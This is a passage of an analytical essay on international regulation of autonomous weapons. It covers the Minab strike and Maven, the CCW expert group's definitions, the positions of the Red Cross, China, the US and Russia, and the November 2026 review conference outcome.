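The Minab case supports arguments both for and against combining data. The strongest argument for it is that an analyst had seen the playground and recorded it, so a system that joined this note to the targeting record might have saved the children. But Maven, which exists to combine data, apparently never received the note, and people who believed that it combined everything had less reason to look for themselves.

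Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would decide between the two views. Researchers would give one group of targeting officers a ranked list and another group the same intelligence unsorted, include a few schools among the barracks, and count how many schools each group approved. Until then, one safeguard could follow the order of steps in the aircraft experiments. An analyst would look at a recent image of each site and record what she thinks it is before seeing Maven's label, and any disagreement would stop the strike until someone had resolved it. At ten minutes a site, 340 targets a day would take about 57 hours, or about seven analysts on eight-hour shifts.

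## Where the UN talks would draw a line

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Maven, because an officer approves each strike it recommends. The Diplomatic Insight's opinion article *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap* objects that this approval may mean little once an algorithm has produced the recommendation. But governments have struggled to agree even on weapons that fire by themselves.

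The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first informal meetings on autonomous weapons to 2014. In 2016 the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

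### Why a treaty needs a threshold

A law can regulate something that comes in degrees, but it must at some point separate what is allowed from what isn't. Blood alcohol varies continuously, but a police officer needs a limit to know whether to arrest a driver. Likewise, a defence ministry needs to know whether it may buy a particular weapon, and other governments need to know when they have grounds to complain.

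The Dutch peace organisation PAX argues that states must draw a clear line because autonomy is a continuum. In a passage quoted in a student guide from Old Dominion University, PAX describes a "slippery slope" on which the human role gradually shrinks. When no single step looks decisive, nobody has to stop at any of them unless governments have agreed on a limit beforehand.

A treaty, however, needs two lines: one between the weapons it covers and those it doesn't, and another between the covered weapons it bans and those it allows. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, calls the definition one of the main stumbling blocks to an international response. This is probably partly because governments treat the two lines as one and fear that any weapon inside the definition will eventually be banned.

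### The Red Cross: a broad definition with graded limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross focuses on what it calls a weapon's "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets. Its definition, which *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) presents alongside the American one, covers weapons that perform these functions without human intervention. As a result, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026), the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

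This definition covers the "decide" and "act" stages of the OODA loop and treats autonomy as either present or absent. Phalanx counts as autonomous, and so would a robot sent into a village to hunt soldiers. The Red Cross distinguishes between the two through the rules it attaches to the definition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright: those whose effects users cannot adequately predict and limit, and those that target people. For the second kind, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would cover a weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or one whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.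 It also warns that police forces might use such weapons and that armed groups might acquire them.

For the rest, it proposes limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the scale of the operation. The limit on targets would allow only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can be a lawful target only while it carries troops, and it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a weapon finds it. The rule would make orientation easier for the machine, which would only have to recognise an object, not work out how people are using it.

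The other limits follow from the Red Cross's view of when a person must judge an attack. The Red Cross holds that each attack begins when someone activates the weapon, and that the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. A user could judge this for a weapon active for half an hour over an empty stretch of sea, but hardly for one active for a day over a busy coast.

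Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, disputes this in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the particular object they will strike. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets, Sari writes, doesn't show that the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. The officer at the bridge could decide beforehand that launchers were lawful targets and set the software's confidence threshold, but he couldn't check a vehicle that hadn't arrived yet. Sari concludes that the software must do part of the legal checking. If the law reserved all of it for people, every weapon that selects its own targets would be illegal, which the Red Cross doesn't claim.

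Sari sees three ways to handle the judgements that remain after activation. The weapon could hand control back to a person, which takes time. It could make the judgements itself, although it is widely agreed that current machines can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or its designers could make it break off whenever a strike would require a judgement it can't make, including whenever it predicted damage to civilian property, but an army would then lose many legitimate shots.

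His argument weakens the Red Cross's account of when the legal judgement takes place, but it does much less to weaken the limits the Red Cross proposes. If the software has to tell launchers from ice-cream vans, a smaller area and a shorter flight reduce the number of vans it could mistake for launchers.

### China's list and the defence of existing law

China has said that it favours a ban, but on a very narrow class of weapons. Its working paper of 2022 gives "unacceptable" autonomous weapons five features:

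- they carry enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and extend their own abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must meet all five criteria to fall under China's test, the test covers almost nothing that an army would want to buy. A commander has no use for a weapon that attacks regardless of the target, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. A working stop button would be enough to exclude a drone that hunts soldiers. The test includes all four stages of the loop, but it counts a weapon as autonomous only at the far end of the spectrum.

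Britain's 2017 military doctrine set a different high threshold by reserving the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand a commander's higher-level intent. This requirement concerns the orient stage of the OODA loop, and no weapon then in service met it.

The United States defines autonomous weapons broadly in its directive but resists new treaty law about them. In 2023, it and six allies proposed draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons that armed forces could not use without violating existing humanitarian law. Under this approach, legality depends on whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians and avoids excessive harm, regardless of which stages of the loop the machine performs. As under the directive, the amount of human judgment can vary.

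Russia takes a similar view. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that he saw no convincing case for more prohibitions and that states should choose their own forms of human control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. This may be true in some cases, since a more accurate weapon may need a smaller warhead, but it doesn't explain why each state should judge its own controls.

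Many other governments favour what diplomats call the two-tier approach. A Swiss delegate described it in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". The proposals from the Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots both take this form. Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

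| Approach | Stages of the loop it covers | How it treats autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross definition | Decide and act | Present or absent |
| Red Cross limits | Orient, through the type of target; observe and act, through area, time and scale | Graded |
| China's unacceptable weapons | All four, with no way to stop the action | Present or absent, at a very high threshold |
| British doctrine of 2017 | Orient | Present or absent, at a very high threshold |
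| US position in the talks | No particular stage; the lawfulness of the attack matters | Present or absent in the directive's definition; human judgment graded by context |
| Two-tier approach | Decide and act to define the weapons; potentially all four to regulate them | Present or absent for coverage, graded for the rules |

### The Harpy under each test

These approaches differ widely on the Harpy, which circles over an area and dives at any hostile radar it detects. According to Sari, the Harpy compares each signal with a stored library of enemy radars and breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting.

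| Test | Is the Harpy autonomous? | May an army use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Yes | Yes, against military radars, if the area and duration are tight enough |
| China | Probably, but that isn't enough to make it "unacceptable" | Not banned: it is selective and doesn't learn in flight |
| British doctrine of 2017 | No | The question doesn't arise |
| US | Yes | Yes, within existing law |
| Stop Killer Robots | Yes | Only if people can meaningfully control it |

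None of the proposed tests would ban the Harpy by name, and the Red Cross lists military radars among acceptable targets. The disagreement is over the conditions of use. The Red Cross's limits would probably allow a one-hour search of a desert where the enemy has its air defences, but they might not allow the same weapon, with the same target library, to search for nine hours along a coast that allied ships also use. The Red Cross has set no numerical limits on time or area, so a government could argue that the longer mission complied.

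China's paper also describes "acceptable" weapons, which people can suspend at any time. A Harpy falls into the large gap the paper leaves between acceptable and unacceptable weapons if its crew can't call it back after launch.

If the same aircraft had a camera and software that looks for soldiers, the Red Cross would ban it, however short the flight. China would not ban it if the aircraft had a stop button, and the United States would ask whether it could tell soldiers from civilians and from men who had surrendered. The tests differ most on this weapon, which is cheap to build and which several armies may be close to having.

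### The experts' text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of 18 December, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand, so the officer's rule at the bridge would not have excluded his software.

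The group had dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. The word matters because the definition joins its three verbs with "and". If a weapon must do all three things alone to be covered, a government could have someone perform a token part of the identification and say that the treaty does not apply. Sari would remove the word and treat identification as part of selection.

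The December draft also contained the graded part of the Red Cross's approach. It said states should restrict the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. It said they should also ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time, or that the weapon could destroy or disable itself.

The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of its last session, on the night of 4 September 2026. Hours earlier, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had put his understanding of the definition on record. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition. The group had considered but not adopted wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

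He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which closely resembles the one that makes the Pentagon's categories hard to apply. He said a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon chooses within it, the weapon still meets the definition. The definition therefore covers a missile that searches a square of sea for any frigate of a given type.

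An older US Army missile design shows how the distinction would work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) describes the missile as designed to release six submunitions, each of which would search for an armoured vehicle and attack it. If officers have found a column of tanks and fire at it, they have determined the group, and the weapon seems to fall outside the definition. If they fire at a valley where they expect tanks, it falls inside. The chair gave no rule for cases where the column was seen some time before firing, such as six hours earlier.

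Governments reached consensus by deleting parts of the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had references to design and development, ethics, and a weapon's predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability removed. The last four concern orientation, as they would have required people to be able to foresee how the software would label an object and to find out afterwards why it did. The chair had already removed a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he thought "should" would weaken states' existing duties.

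In August, the Red Cross had asked for its proposed ban on weapons that target people and for the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature, which earlier drafts had included. It warned that without such additions the text would only restate existing law. Türkiye wanted the text to do only that, and placed on record that "must" in the report reflects obligations states already have and creates no new ones. The final text still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. It therefore draws the first line, around the weapons a treaty would cover, much more clearly than the second.

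### November 2026: two more years

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it open negotiations on binding rules. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, puts support for binding rules at around 100 countries by November. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and under the consensus rule one objection would have been enough to block them.

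The conference instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called it a "watered-down mandate". Both have a point. Since 2023 the group had been allowed to formulate only *elements* of an instrument, so it is now closer to writing one. But the states that opposed a binding treaty in November can oppose one again in 2028, and Austria had warned in September that more deliberation would not settle the remaining issues.

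The conference spent part of its week on procedure. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over the rules forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. In December 2024 it adopted one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved another in November 2025 by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions and the United States and Russia voting against. In October 2026 the committee approved a call to negotiate an instrument, with the support of 163 states according to the Red Cross. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December. Its resolutions aren't binding, but they show that a large majority exists.

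That majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia says discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty could include the stricter Red Cross rules, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and those that opposed binding rules in November would probably stay out.

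### Could governments escape a graded rule?

Critics of treating autonomy as a spectrum fear that it would let a government evade any ban. Suppose a treaty prohibited weapons with "too much" autonomy. A government with a drone that hunts soldiers could give an operator three seconds to cancel each attack, describe the drone as moderately autonomous and keep it. The December draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" would make such evasion easier. Delegations have complained that the phrase is vague, and Sari expects each state will end up deciding what it means.

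The vagueness comes from the wording, though, and a graded rule can be exact. For example, a treaty could allow an autonomous weapon to search for at most 60 minutes, over at most 20 square kilometres, and to make one attack. A weapon that searched for 90 minutes would break the rule. A definition that treats autonomy as either present or absent is no harder to evade than a graded one, as the dispute over "identify" showed.

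Exact numerical limits also have a weakness, because ten minutes over a market can be more dangerous than ten hours over an empty ocean. Negotiators would need separate limits for different surroundings, or a single maximum that applied everywhere in addition to the existing duty to protect civilians. They would also need a way to check compliance, such as flight records that someone outside the military could read.

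### Old defences and new weapons

A fixed line attracts the opposite complaint. A high line, like China's, misses weapons that armies are about to build, while a low one covers weapons that governments have long accepted. Sari gives Phalanx as an example of an old system that meets the current definitions, and the student guide from Old Dominion University points out that landmines and booby traps would also count if the only test were killing without explicit human direction.

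A broad treaty definition does not by itself ban the weapons it covers, contrary to the assumption in the first half of the complaint. The December draft also expressly left room to exclude certain types of system. Phalanx might not even need an exclusion, because it could already meet the Red Cross's limits. It shoots at missiles, which are military by nature, and it does so close to the ship and for a few seconds.

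Patriot is a harder case because its software labelled a Tornado jet as a missile. A rule about the type of target works only as well as the software identifies targets, which is a good reason to restore the deleted words on predictability and reliability. Excluding all "defensive" weapons would be worse. The same missile can protect a fleet or attack one, so the experts were wise to base their definition on what a weapon can do.

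That choice also answers part of the complaint about new weapons. The chair's version doesn't depend on artificial intelligence, learning or any particular sensor, so it would still cover a future weapon that used a different technology. But Sari warns that formulas based on today's division of work between people and machines will soon be out of date. An army could keep its next weapon outside the treaty by having an officer approve every strike in two seconds, unless the treaty also specifies what the officer must be able to see and how long she must have to look.
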